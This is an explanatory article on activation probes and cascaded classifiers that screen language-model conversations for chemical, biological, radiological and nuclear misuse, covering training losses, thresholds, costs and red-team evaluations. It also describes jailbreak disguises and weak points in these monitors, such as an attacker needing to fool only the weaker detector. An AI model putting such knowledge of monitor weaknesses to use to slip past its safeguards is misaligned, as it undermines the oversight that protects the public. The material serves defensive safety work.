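# Activation probes as safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse

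## What an activation probe is and what it is meant to prevent

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal state of a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) while the model processes a conversation. Researchers have built probes for many purposes, including spotting conversations that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and stopping the answer before the user sees it. Their main appeal is that they add little computation, because the language model has already produced the internal state they read.

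CBRN misuse of a language model means using it to get knowledge or practical help towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The user may be a novice or a trained, government-backed team. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the 2026 threat assessment in which US intelligence agencies concluded that several states probably still run offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic, which makes Claude, worries that frontier models could speed up those programmes. CBRN misuse may be very rare, but a single success could kill a great many people, so developers guard against it more heavily than against most other misuse.

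Biology gets most of the attention. Anthropic made biological weapons a major initial focus when it first activated its CBRN protections, for Claude Opus 4, because of the possible consequences. Much of the research on probes also focuses on biology, and good results on biological questions may not carry over to questions about radioactive material, for example.

Biological knowledge is also dual use, meaning that it serves both legitimate work and weapons. A vaccine researcher has to know how a virus enters human cells and which parts of it the immune system recognises, and someone with bad intentions would want to know the same things. Anthropic observes that sophisticated actors exploit this ambiguity by presenting dangerous tasks as ordinary research. For that reason, it released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, which is safe enough but hinders vaccine researchers.

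### How much help models give

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public trial of the question in a real laboratory, and its results were muted. The trial recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, who worked alone for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. Their five tasks included using a pipette, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type common in gene therapy. Together the tasks model the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. 76 participants were randomly assigned to use the internet without AI tools, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers running.

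Few participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the fact, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval, 0.74 to 2.62, includes both a mild hindrance and more than a doubling. People with AI also got further before they stopped, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked.

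This is weak evidence that models are harmless. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. The participants were novices, who may not notice when a model is wrong, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

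Developers have to decide on safeguards without waiting for better trials. Anthropic sorts its models by two capability levels. At CB-1, a model can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. At CB-2, it can do the equivalent for novel weapons, which take rare expertise to make. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, according to the model's *System Card* (22 September 2026).

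In its *Transparency Hub* (2026), a set of plain-language summaries, Anthropic acknowledges in the entry for the slightly older Claude Fable 5.1 that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes the lower threshold. CB-1 therefore records a risk that Anthropic can no longer rule out, which is consistent with the trial's modest numbers.

The case against CB-2 relies on expert testers, who found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers because it relied on their abstracts, and made scientific errors that a user without expertise would miss. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review of the same kind of judgement about Claude Mythos 5.1 (the restricted-access version of Fable 5.1), highlights how much Anthropic depends on evaluations that need a lot of human labour. Such judgements are slow to repeat for every new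 model.

The levels alone do not determine what a safeguard has to block. According to Anthropic, the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also count as CB-1 and have filters against help with known weapons. Opus 5.5 is below CB-2 too, but it has broader safeguards that also restrict dual-use research biology. A question about a virus might therefore be allowed on one model and blocked on another from the same company.

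### From tokens to a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every list, mixing in information from other tokens, usually earlier ones. The numbers that the layers produce are called activations. The model uses the last layer's activations to choose the next token, then repeats the process.

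A token's activations change with context. The token "culture" starts out as the same list of numbers in a sentence about yoghurt and in one about opera, but the two lists differ some layers later because continuing the text depends on which meaning applies. Broader properties of a conversation, such as its subject or what the user seems to want, also affect the activations. If a property affects them consistently, a simple calculation can detect it.

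A linear probe is the simplest such calculation. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

$$z = w \cdot h + b$$

Here *h* is the list of activations for a token at some layer, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The result *z* is the logit, or raw score. A score above zero favours the harmful label. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the score into a number between 0 and 1 that can be read as a probability. To find the weights, developers run labelled examples through the language model, record the activations, and adjust *w* and *b* until harmful examples score high and harmless ones low. The language model itself does not change. A linear probe on one layer has a few thousand weights, while the language model may have many billions.

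Probes began as a research tool. In 2016 Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio attached linear classifiers to the successive layers of image-recognition networks to see how easily a straight-line rule could separate the categories at each layer. Separation got easier in deeper layers. The scores were meant only as measurements, not as a basis for action. Researchers then argued at length about what probes prove, because a layer can contain information that the network doesn't use. This hardly matters for a safety monitor, which only needs its scores to be accurate.

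Later researchers trained probes on language models to detect deception, hazardous information and truthfulness. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect a broader category, conversations in which the model's output, such as medical advice, could have serious real-world consequences. They trained their main probes on the 31st of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models at the same task, using roughly a millionth of the computation.

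In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues applied probes directly to weapons misuse. They trained linear probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about building biological weapons. They also noted that people will try to defeat a safeguard, but the attackers whose prompts they used for testing did not know about the probes.

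### The probe among the other safeguards

The first safeguard, before any monitor, is the model itself, which developers train to refuse dangerous requests. This often works when the request is direct, but a jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets the model to answer anyway. Developers can respond by training the model more heavily to refuse, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that this can damage its general performance and gives developers less flexibility to patch it when a new jailbreak appears.

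An external classifier avoids this because it is a separate language model, which developers can update on its own. It reads the text of the conversation and judges whether it is harmful, but it adds to the cost of every message. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that using the small Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises the cost of running the system by about 25%. A probe does the same kind of job at almost no cost, but has less capacity for subtle judgement. The two work well together in a cascade, where a cheap detector screens everything and passes only the suspicious cases to an expensive one. Anthropic's production system, Constitutional Classifiers++, uses a probe in such a cascade.

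All of these work within seconds on a single conversation. Account monitoring is slower, but it lets the developer look for patterns across a user's activity and close the account. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

Access controls limit what a model will do according to who is asking. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is open only to customers in Anthropic's trusted-access programmes and its Claude Security product. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that organisations whose biological research triggers Opus 5.5's filters can apply to a Life Sciences Verification Program. A probe cannot replace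 these controls, because a vaccine laboratory and an impostor can type the same sentence, and if the rest of the conversation is also the same, the activations will be the same.

A detector can also judge different parts of a conversation:

- **The request alone.** The system can stop a conversation before the model writes a word. Cunningham and colleagues chose this version, partly because users' input makes up the great majority of the tokens that a system processes. The weakness is the innocent-looking question that draws out a dangerous answer.
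- **The answer alone.** This catches harmful content whatever the question looked like. But "heat the second one gently for an hour" could come from a recipe for custard, and without the question there is no way to tell.
- **The whole exchange.** The detector reads the answer in the light of the request, which resolves many such cases.

Timing matters for the last two. If the detector runs only after the answer is complete, the user has either already read it or had to wait for it. Streaming detection scores the answer token by token while the model is still writing. Probes suit this well because the activations for each token exist as soon as the model has processed it, whereas a separate classifier lags at least one step behind.

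### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

A probe produces a score, and someone has to decide how high a score must be before the system acts. That cut-off is the threshold. Take an invented test with 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless exchanges:

| | Flagged, of 100 harmful | Flagged, of 10,000 harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 90 | 100 |
| High threshold | 60 | 10 |

The true-positive rate is the share of harmful exchanges that the detector flags, which is 90% at the low threshold and 60% at the high one. The false-positive rate, or false-alarm rate, is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags, which is 1% at the low threshold and 0.1% at the high one. With the higher threshold, the detector flags 90 fewer harmless exchanges but misses 30 more harmful ones. Reducing both kinds of error requires a better detector, because changing the threshold reduces one only by increasing the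 other.

Harmful exchanges are far rarer in real traffic than in the table. Suppose 10 exchanges in a million are harmful. At the low threshold, with a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector catches nine of them but also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99.9% of its alarms are false. If each alarm blocks an answer, the safeguard mostly blocks innocent people. This is why developers care so much about false-positive rates of 0.1% and below.

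Researchers often summarize a detector's performance in one number, without choosing a threshold, by using the AUROC. This is the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect ranking.

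The AUROC can badly overstate a detector's performance. Thresholds with a false-positive rate below 1% occupy one hundredth of the horizontal axis, so a detector could detect nothing at those thresholds and lose at most one percentage point of AUROC. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use a log-space AUROC, which plots the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%. Rates below 1% then take up half of the axis.

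McKenzie and colleagues report a real example of the gap. Their preferred probe had an average AUROC above 95% on the data they used for development. On separate test data, with the false-positive rate held at 1%, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. They conclude that neither probes nor most of the alternatives could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. The same probes look much better as a first filter, where an alarm only sends the conversation to a second, more careful check. A false-positive rate of 20% or even 40% may be tolerable in that role, and the probes catch substantially more at those rates.

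## How a probe turns internal activity into a decision to block

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the pipeline that Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe scores every exchange as it unfolds, and a larger external classifier also assesses the exchange when the probe's score is high. A finished exchange can be labeled harmful or harmless, but the probe has to score it token by token, before the answer is complete, and much of the design deals with this difficulty.

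### Training exchanges from a constitution

Anthropic trains its classifiers on exchanges that language models generate from a constitution, a set of plain-language rules about what a model may and may not help with. In the example from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly restricted class under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

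*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach for chemical weapons and explains how the rules become training data. A language model split the constitution into single rules. The researchers also had a model invent experts and amateurs who might make requests, then combined every rule and every person with situations such as a role-play or an appeal to authority. For each combination, they generated one request for prohibited information and one legitimate scientific question on a related topic. They used a version of Claude Sonnet 4 trained to be helpful without any constraint on harmful content, because the ordinary version would probably refuse to write the requests for prohibited information.

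The training data needs legitimate chemistry questions because, if all the harmless examples were about cooking and football, a probe could get a perfect training score just by detecting chemistry. It also helps to disguise some prompts. In their 2025 study of low-compute classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues put prompts into other languages, ciphers and jailbreak templates so that the training data would cover more than the obvious wording.

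Every exchange also needs a label *y*, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. For the 2026 probe, a large external classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4 assigned the labels, which could also take values in between, such as 0.9 for an exchange that is very probably harmful. Plain yes-or-no labels worked about as well. About a quarter of the available exchanges was enough to train the probe, and more data did not improve it. Because the probe learns what counts as harmful only from its labels, it is likely to reproduce errors caused by a badly placed rule in the constitution or a systematic mistake by the labelling classifier.

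### A score for every token

The simple probe described earlier uses the activations of one layer. Cunningham and colleagues join the activations of all layers into one long list and take a weighted sum of that:

$$\psi_t = [\phi_t^{(1)}; \phi_t^{(2)}; \ldots; \phi_t^{(L)}], \qquad z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b$$

Here $\phi_t^{(1)}$ is the list of activations for token *t* at the first layer, *L* is the number of layers, and the semicolons mean the lists are joined end to end. The weights *W* now cover the joined list $\psi_t$, and $z_t$ is the logit for that token. The constant *b* and the sigmoid function, written σ below, work as before.

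Combining activations from different layers lets one probe use information that is easier to detect at some layers than at others. The developer also does not have to choose a single layer. Probes that read fewer layers consistently let more attacks through.

These long lists take up a lot of storage. In a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, $\psi_t$ contains 188,416 numbers. The CBRN exchanges that He and colleagues used averaged about 3,000 tokens. At two bytes per number, the activations for one exchange of that length would fill more than a gigabyte. Cunningham and colleagues found that storing and loading this much data took far longer than recomputing it, so they reran the language model during training and used the activations immediately. Training a linear probe takes so little computation that they could train several versions at once on the same activations.

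Activations can also come from different places within a layer. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) part then transforms each token's list on its own. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream, where most earlier researchers attached their probes. In tests by He and colleagues, probes on the attention or MLP outputs gave better detection. For chemistry, MLP outputs were best in all three models they tested, while for biology the best choice depended on the model. A developer therefore has to test the options for each model and subject.

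### One label for a whole exchange

Scores vary too much from token to token for a single token to be a good basis for a decision. Averaging over the whole exchange, however, can hide a short dangerous passage. If 50 tokens in a 3,000-token exchange score +3 and the rest score −2, the average is about −1.9, barely higher than if the passage were absent. In the 2025 study, a probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest external classifier in the comparison.

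The 2026 probe uses a compromise during training, the average of the latest *M* scores:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

The index *k* counts backwards from the current token, and the window length *M* is 16 tokens, or roughly a dozen English words. Cunningham and colleagues got the best results at about this length, and much shorter or much longer windows did worse.

Training then compares these averages with the label, which applies to the whole exchange rather than to each token. Two conversations might open with the same harmless question about storing vaccines, after which one discusses refrigerators and the other turns to weapons. The shared opening is labeled 0 in the first conversation and 1 in the second. If training required a match with the label at every token, the best the probe could do on this harmless opening would be a logit of zero, or a 50% chance of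 harm.

The solution is to give most of the weight to the tokens where the probe is most suspicious:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\,\ell\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the total penalty that training tries to reduce, and *T* is the number of tokens in the exchange. The function ℓ is the binary cross-entropy, defined for a predicted probability *p* as

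$$\ell(y,p) = -y\ln p-(1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

The loss is close to zero when the prediction agrees with the label and large when the prediction is confidently wrong. The weights $w_t$ come from the softmax function, so they add up to 1 and increase exponentially with the window's score. The temperature τ controls how concentrated they are, from nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring window when τ is small to an almost even spread when τ is large. Cunningham and colleagues use τ = 1. The sum starts at the sixteenth token because earlier windows are not yet full.

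An invented example with only two scored positions shows the effect. The probe gives the early position −4 and the late one +4:

| Label of the exchange | Penalty at early position | Penalty at late position | Total with equal weights | Total with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4.02 | 0.02 | 2.02 | 0.02 |
| Harmless | 0.02 | 4.02 | 2.02 | 4.02 |

If the exchange turns harmful only at the end, the probe is right to give a low score at the start and a high one later. Equal weights still produce a penalty of 2.02. Softmax weighting gives the early position a weight of about 0.0003, so its penalty is close to zero. If the exchange is harmless, the high late score is a false alarm, and softmax weighting roughly doubles the penalty for it. Softmax weighting suits a streaming system, where one alarm can cut off the rest of an answer.

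The weights have to depend on the sign of the score as well as its size. If they depended on size alone, a strongly negative score such as −4 during a harmless opening would get a large weight, and the original problem would return.

Cunningham and colleagues also tried using the highest probability so far as the prediction at each token. This is closer to how the system operates, since it stops an answer at the first alarm. But training can then adjust the probe only through the single highest-scoring position, which can make learning difficult. They tried introducing this rule gradually, but softmax weighting with 16-token averages still did better.

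In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues used softmax weights to combine the token scores of a finished conversation into one verdict. The 2026 probe applies the weights to the penalties instead, so it has a usable score at every token.

### The running score in use

Once the probe is guarding a model, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token mean:

$$\hat z_t = \gamma z_t + (1-\gamma)\hat z_{t-1}$$

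The running score after token *t* is $\hat z_t$, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the newest token contributes. The system has to store only the previous running score, whereas a sliding mean needs the last 16 token scores. Each token's influence fades gradually, halving about every seven tokens at γ = 0.1.

Cunningham and colleagues do not give the value of γ in their production system. The 2025 study used 0.5, applied to probabilities rather than logits, so the newest token contributes half of the score. A study by He and colleagues used 0.1. Detection got steadily worse as they raised γ to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so giving earlier tokens more weight seems to help.

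The probe is trained with a sliding mean over 16 tokens but deployed with a moving average, which creates a small mismatch. The newest token has a weight of about 6% in the sliding mean and 10% in the moving average at γ = 0.1, so a sudden spike has more effect in deployment than in training. Cunningham and colleagues did not try training with the moving average because the sliding mean already worked well.

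In the 2025 study, Cunningham and colleagues tested another way to get a single score from a long prompt. They added a question at the end, asking whether the text contained harmful biological information, and applied the probe to the question's last token. The question may lead the language model to gather the relevant information at that token. This worked about as well as the moving average, but the added computation is no longer negligible because the model has to process the question.

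### One extreme token against sustained evidence

Even with smoothing, a probe can flag a harmless request because it contains alarming words. He et al. trained a probe with the 2026 method and gave it a request from a science-fiction writer who wanted names for made-up diseases and was considering "Neo-Ebola". The probe wrongly classified the request as harmful. They attribute such mistakes partly to the softmax weights, which let a few high-scoring windows dominate training. They changed the loss in two ways.

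One change, top-K pooling, averages the *K* windows with the highest scores:

$$z_{\text{seq}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}_K}\bar z_t$$

Here $\mathcal{T}_K$ is the set of those windows, and *K* is 8. Training then compares this one number with the label, using the same cross-entropy ℓ. In a harmful exchange, training raises only the eight highest window scores, so again it doesn't teach the probe to score a harmless opening as harmful. In a harmless exchange, it lowers the eight highest scores.

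The other change is a variance penalty, which discourages uneven scores. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

$$p_t=\sigma(\bar z_t/\tau_s), \qquad \mu=\frac{\sum_t p_t\bar z_t}{\sum_t p_t}, \qquad V=\frac{\sum_t p_t(\bar z_t-\mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t}$$

Each window gets a weight $p_t$, which is larger for more suspicious windows. The constant $\tau_s$, set to 2, controls how sharply the weight rises. The weighted average of the scores is μ, and *V* measures how far the windows spread around it. The complete loss is

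$$\mathcal{L}=\ell\big(y,\sigma(z_{\text{seq}})\big)+\lambda(1-y)V$$

with λ = 0.01. The factor (1 − *y*) is zero for harmful exchanges, so the penalty applies only to harmless ones. A harmful conversation may quite naturally have peaks, for example at the request and again at a later elaboration. When He and colleagues applied the penalty to every exchange, detection got worse in most of their comparisons.

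To see what these rules do, suppose that ordinary tokens in a long exchange score −1. In one case a single token scores +7, in another a single token scores +31, and in the last case 40 tokens in a row score +1. The numbers are invented, and the table gives the highest value that each rule produces:

| Rule | One token at +7 | One token at +31 | 40 tokens at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token score | +7.00 | +31.00 | +1.00 |
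| 16-token mean | −0.50 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Mean of the eight highest windows | −0.50 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Moving average of token scores, γ = 0.1 | −0.20 | +2.20 | +0.97 |
| Moving average of 16-token means, γ = 0.1 | −0.59 | +0.63 | +0.93 |

The 16-token mean scores the token at +7 below the sustained passage, because 15 neighbours at −1 bring its average down to −0.5, while the sustained passage stays at +1. But the token at +31 gets the same average as the sustained passage, and top-K pooling does not separate them either. Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so one extreme token in the middle of an exchange raises the scores of 16 windows, and all eight of the highest windows can score high because of that token.

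Top-K pooling requires several windows to support a harmful verdict together, as He and colleagues describe, but those windows can overlap and may all reflect the same piece of evidence. *K* would have to be above 16 to guarantee that the average included a window without the extreme token, and the team found that 16 already worked worse than 8. Choosing windows at least 16 tokens apart would prevent this overlap. In the example, one window would then average +1 and the other seven −1, for a pooled score of −0.75.

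Pooling helps with narrower peaks. Suppose two alarming words, each scoring +15, are 12 tokens apart. Only four windows contain both words, and these average +1. Windows with one of the words average 0. The highest window scores +1, but the mean of the top eight windows is +0.5. Cases like this may explain some of the improvement that He and colleagues measured, which was large for biology and smaller for chemistry.

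In real activations, one alarming word can raise the scores of many words after it, so a long run of high scores may have a single cause. This makes it even harder to distinguish a spike from sustained evidence.

The variance penalty acts on the extreme token more directly. In a harmless exchange with 100 windows, where the 16 windows around the +31 token average +1 and the other 84 average −1, *V* is 0.73. With λ at 0.01, the penalty adds only 0.007 to a cross-entropy of 1.31, so it has little effect at this stage. It matters more once training has pushed the scores down. If the 16 windows average −3 and the others −8, the cross-entropy is about 0.05 and the variance term about 0.06, so training continues to flatten the peak even though the exchange already scores as clearly harmless.

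He and colleagues intend the penalty to make neighbouring windows agree, but it applies to any variation in the scores, whatever the order of the windows. It also has almost no effect on a harmless conversation whose scores are high throughout, since *V* is then close to zero. A long technical discussion between specialists could produce such scores.

Both changes affect only training. In use, the probe still relies on a moving average, and He and colleagues give two versions of it. Their main text smooths the 16-token means, while an appendix smooths the raw token scores. In the last two rows of the table, the extreme token reaches +2.20 with raw scores, well above the sustained passage, but the sustained passage scores higher with 16-token means. However, using 16-token means requires the system to keep the last 16 scores again.

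### The cascade

The external classifier that checks suspicious exchanges is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic trained further for the task. The system combines its logit with the probe's:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose a pharmacology student asks why some nerve agents and some dementia drugs act on the same enzyme. The probe reacts to the subject and gives a score of +2.0, a probability of 88%. The classifier identifies the question as textbook material and gives −4.0, or about 2%. The final score is 0.55 × 2.0 + 0.45 × (−4.0) = −0.7. If the system blocks only scores above zero, it lets the answer continue.

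With these weights, the classifier reverses the probe only if its logit is about 1.2 times as far below zero as the probe's is above it. Had the classifier given −2.0 (12%), the final score would have been +0.2 and the system would have blocked the answer, even though the classifier is the stronger detector and had rated the answer as probably harmless.

In the simpler cascade of the 2025 study, the more compute-intensive classifier alone judged whatever reached it. Keeping the probe's score is useful if the two detectors make different mistakes, and some evidence suggests they do. Cunningham and colleagues ranked attempted jailbreaks by each detector's score. The rankings from the probe and the Haiku-based classifier agreed less than those from two external classifiers did. All of them learned from the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from using activations instead of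 text.

The exact weights seem to matter less than the combination, since equal weights did almost as well as the best ones. Cunningham and colleagues picked the weights that let the fewest attacks through on the same test set they used to report their results, which makes the combination look slightly better than it is.

A cascade needs two thresholds, one for screening and one for blocking. In an earlier version that used a small external classifier instead of a probe, the team set the screening threshold to catch the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming. They set the blocking threshold so that the larger classifier, used alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The screening threshold can be low because a false alarm there leads only to the second check and a short delay.

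The external classifier receives only the exchanges that the probe flags, and it can clear them. The 2025 study warned that an attacker might therefore need to fool only the weaker of the two detectors.

### What the probe costs

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the saving with Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. They assume that the version with 27 billion parameters has 46 layers of 4,096 activations each. A probe on all of them needs one multiplication and one addition per activation:

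$$2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 = 376{,}832$$

The probe uses about 377,000 operations per token. An external classifier has to run a whole language model, which takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. For the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, that is about 8 billion operations per token, or some 21,000 times as many as the probe uses. This estimate slightly understates the classifier's computation because it leaves out work that grows with the length of the conversation.

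The dimensions of the larger model are the paper's assumption, but the conclusion hardly depends on them. If the model had twice as many layers, each twice as wide, the probe would need about 1.5 million operations, still over 5,000 times fewer than the classifier. The probe also has far fewer trainable numbers. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, He and colleagues' probe has 262,000, while the classifier they compared it with adds about 90 million to the model.

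The cost of the whole cascade depends mostly on how often it calls the external classifier. The 2025 study expresses this as

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

where $C_1$ is the cost of screening an exchange, $C_2$ the cost of the expensive check, and *f* the share of harmless exchanges that get as far as the expensive check. Harmful exchanges are so rare that the formula ignores them.

Anthropic's earlier cascade screened all traffic with an external classifier that used about a third as much compute as the main one, and passed on about 10%. If the main classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, more than three quarters of it for screening. A probe reduces the compute needed for screening to almost nothing. With about 5.5% of traffic going to the main classifier, the average falls to about 0.055 units. This simple calculation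 gives roughly an eightfold reduction, the same as Cunningham and colleagues report.

Anthropic estimates that the complete system would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for its first generation of classifiers. The percentage would be higher for a cheaper model, because the Haiku-based classifier costs the same whatever model it guards.

These figures don't include the work of replacing the probe. Activation patterns differ between models, so developers have to train and tune a new probe for each one. They can reuse an external classifier with a new model much more easily because its input is text.

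### OpenAI's monitor starts with the topic

OpenAI's 2025 biology monitor for GPT-5 began with a fast classifier that determined only whether content was related to biology. Only biology-related content went on to a second check, which required more compute. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with their own system, which looks for jailbreak attempts from the start.

The contrast has since narrowed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, still describes a two-tier monitor for all conversations, covering biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Activation classifiers now help screen topics, alongside an updated version of the older topic classifiers. If any of them flags a message, the content goes to a specially trained reasoning model. This model places the answer in OpenAI's classification of threats, if it belongs there, and blocks it if the risk is high.

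For higher-risk uses, OpenAI introduced another set of activation classifiers with the GPT-5.6 models Sol and Terra. These look for harm rather than topic. When the activations suggest that the model may be about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines it, then either resumes the answer or stops it for good. This is close to what Anthropic's probe does, although OpenAI keeps some details of its safeguards in an internal report because they could help attackers. OpenAI has since released newer models with what it calls its "strongest safeguards yet", according to thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

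Screening by topic first is easier. A homework question about cell division and a request for help with a biological weapon are both plainly about biology, so even a weak classifier can flag both and leave a stronger model to tell them apart. The disadvantage is that it takes more compute, because *f* in the formula above becomes the share of traffic that concerns biology instead of the share that looks suspicious. That share may be small for a general chatbot, but in a product for biologists nearly every exchange would go to the reasoning model. Anthropic's probe can let most ordinary biology through without a second check, though it has to separate dangerous from legitimate biology with a single weighted sum.

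## Tests on stored conversations: how much probes detect

The easiest way to measure a detector is to run it on labeled stored conversations and count its mistakes. Researchers can also compare several detectors on the same attacks this way. Most published evidence on CBRN probes comes from such tests. In them, the best probes detect nearly as much as a good external classifier, and the two together detect more than either alone.

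### Two studies from 2025

In a 2025 study, Cunningham and colleagues compared probes on a Claude 3 Sonnet model with separate classifier models of several sizes. The test prompts included about 4,000 dangerous biological questions in various disguises, some of them absent from the training data, and 2,500 prompts that red-teamers had used to get a harmful answer. The probe with a moving average did better than a classifier that uses 2% as much computation as the guarded model, but worse than one that uses 9%.

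They also tried a compromise between a probe and a separate classifier. They retrained a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier and reused the earlier layers' output. The retrained layer slightly outperformed a separate classifier that uses 25% as much computation as the guarded model. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one made no clear difference. Using either the probe or the retrained layer to screen prompts for the largest classifier cut computation more than tenfold with no significant loss of detection.

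A developer who tested the retrained layer only on synthetic examples like those in its training data would have underrated it. On those examples, it looked no better than much smaller classifiers, but it did far better than them on the test prompts. Cunningham and colleagues think the larger model underneath generalises better to unfamiliar prompts.

McKenzie and colleagues tested probes for detecting high-stakes conversations in general, rather than conversations about weapons. The probes averaged an AUROC above 91% on the test sets, but missed most high-stakes conversations at a strict threshold. The researchers trained them on synthetic conversations, and adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where a probe would be used improved its performance significantly. With more examples, the probe outperformed the best monitor it was compared with, a 70-billion-parameter Llama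 model given only instructions. Developers of CBRN safeguards can't easily collect such examples, because real requests for help with weapons are so rare.

The test was also easier than live traffic would be, because the team used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label the conversations and discarded any it marked as ambiguous.

### Seven thousand attacks

For Constitutional Classifiers++, Cunningham and colleagues assembled about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers tried to get CBRN information from a model. They used only red-teamers whose exchanges had never been used to train classifiers, so no detector had learned a particular attacker's habits. They set every detector's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, because without a common false-alarm rate, a detector could score better simply by refusing more.

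An attack succeeds if the answer is harmful and the detector never raises an alarm. A language model checks whether the answer is harmful using a rubric, which lists the key points from the reply of a model without safeguards to the same question. With a probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, or at most about 100 of the 7,000. The external classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better than the probe. Another external classifier, about a third the size of the first, did worse than the probe although it takes far more compute to run.

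The true rate may be higher than 1.4%, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underestimate the attackers' success. The grader judges the whole answer, but an alarm at any point counts as a successful defence, even if it comes in the last sentence, when the user has already read nearly everything. The researchers also cut the conversations off at 20,000 tokens, so the figure doesn't cover longer ones.

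The result depends heavily on the probe's design. In that comparison, the version with neither the 16-token average nor the softmax weights let the most attacks through. Adding either technique helped, and using both worked best. Probes that read fewer layers let more attacks through, so a probe on a single well-chosen layer, as in much earlier research, probably detects somewhat fewer attacks.

### Why a probe and a classifier do better together

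Combining detectors brought a larger gain. When Cunningham and colleagues averaged the logits of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier, substantially fewer attacks succeeded than with either detector alone. Averaging the two external classifiers helped only modestly, even though that pair costs more to run.

Averaging two detectors helps most when they make different mistakes. Different mistakes would also explain why the probe's rankings agreed less with the Haiku-based classifier's than the smaller external classifier's rankings did. Agreement here is Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

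Noise alone probably doesn't explain why the probe correlates less with the Haiku-based classifier than the smaller external classifier does. Random errors lower a correlation, but the probe stops more attacks than the smaller classifier. If noise were the whole explanation, the smaller classifier should have had the lower correlation.

It is harder to tell where the difference comes from. The probe uses activations from Claude Sonnet 4, which is probably larger than either external classifier, so size alone might explain part of the difference. Comparing the probe with an external classifier built on Sonnet 4 would help settle this.

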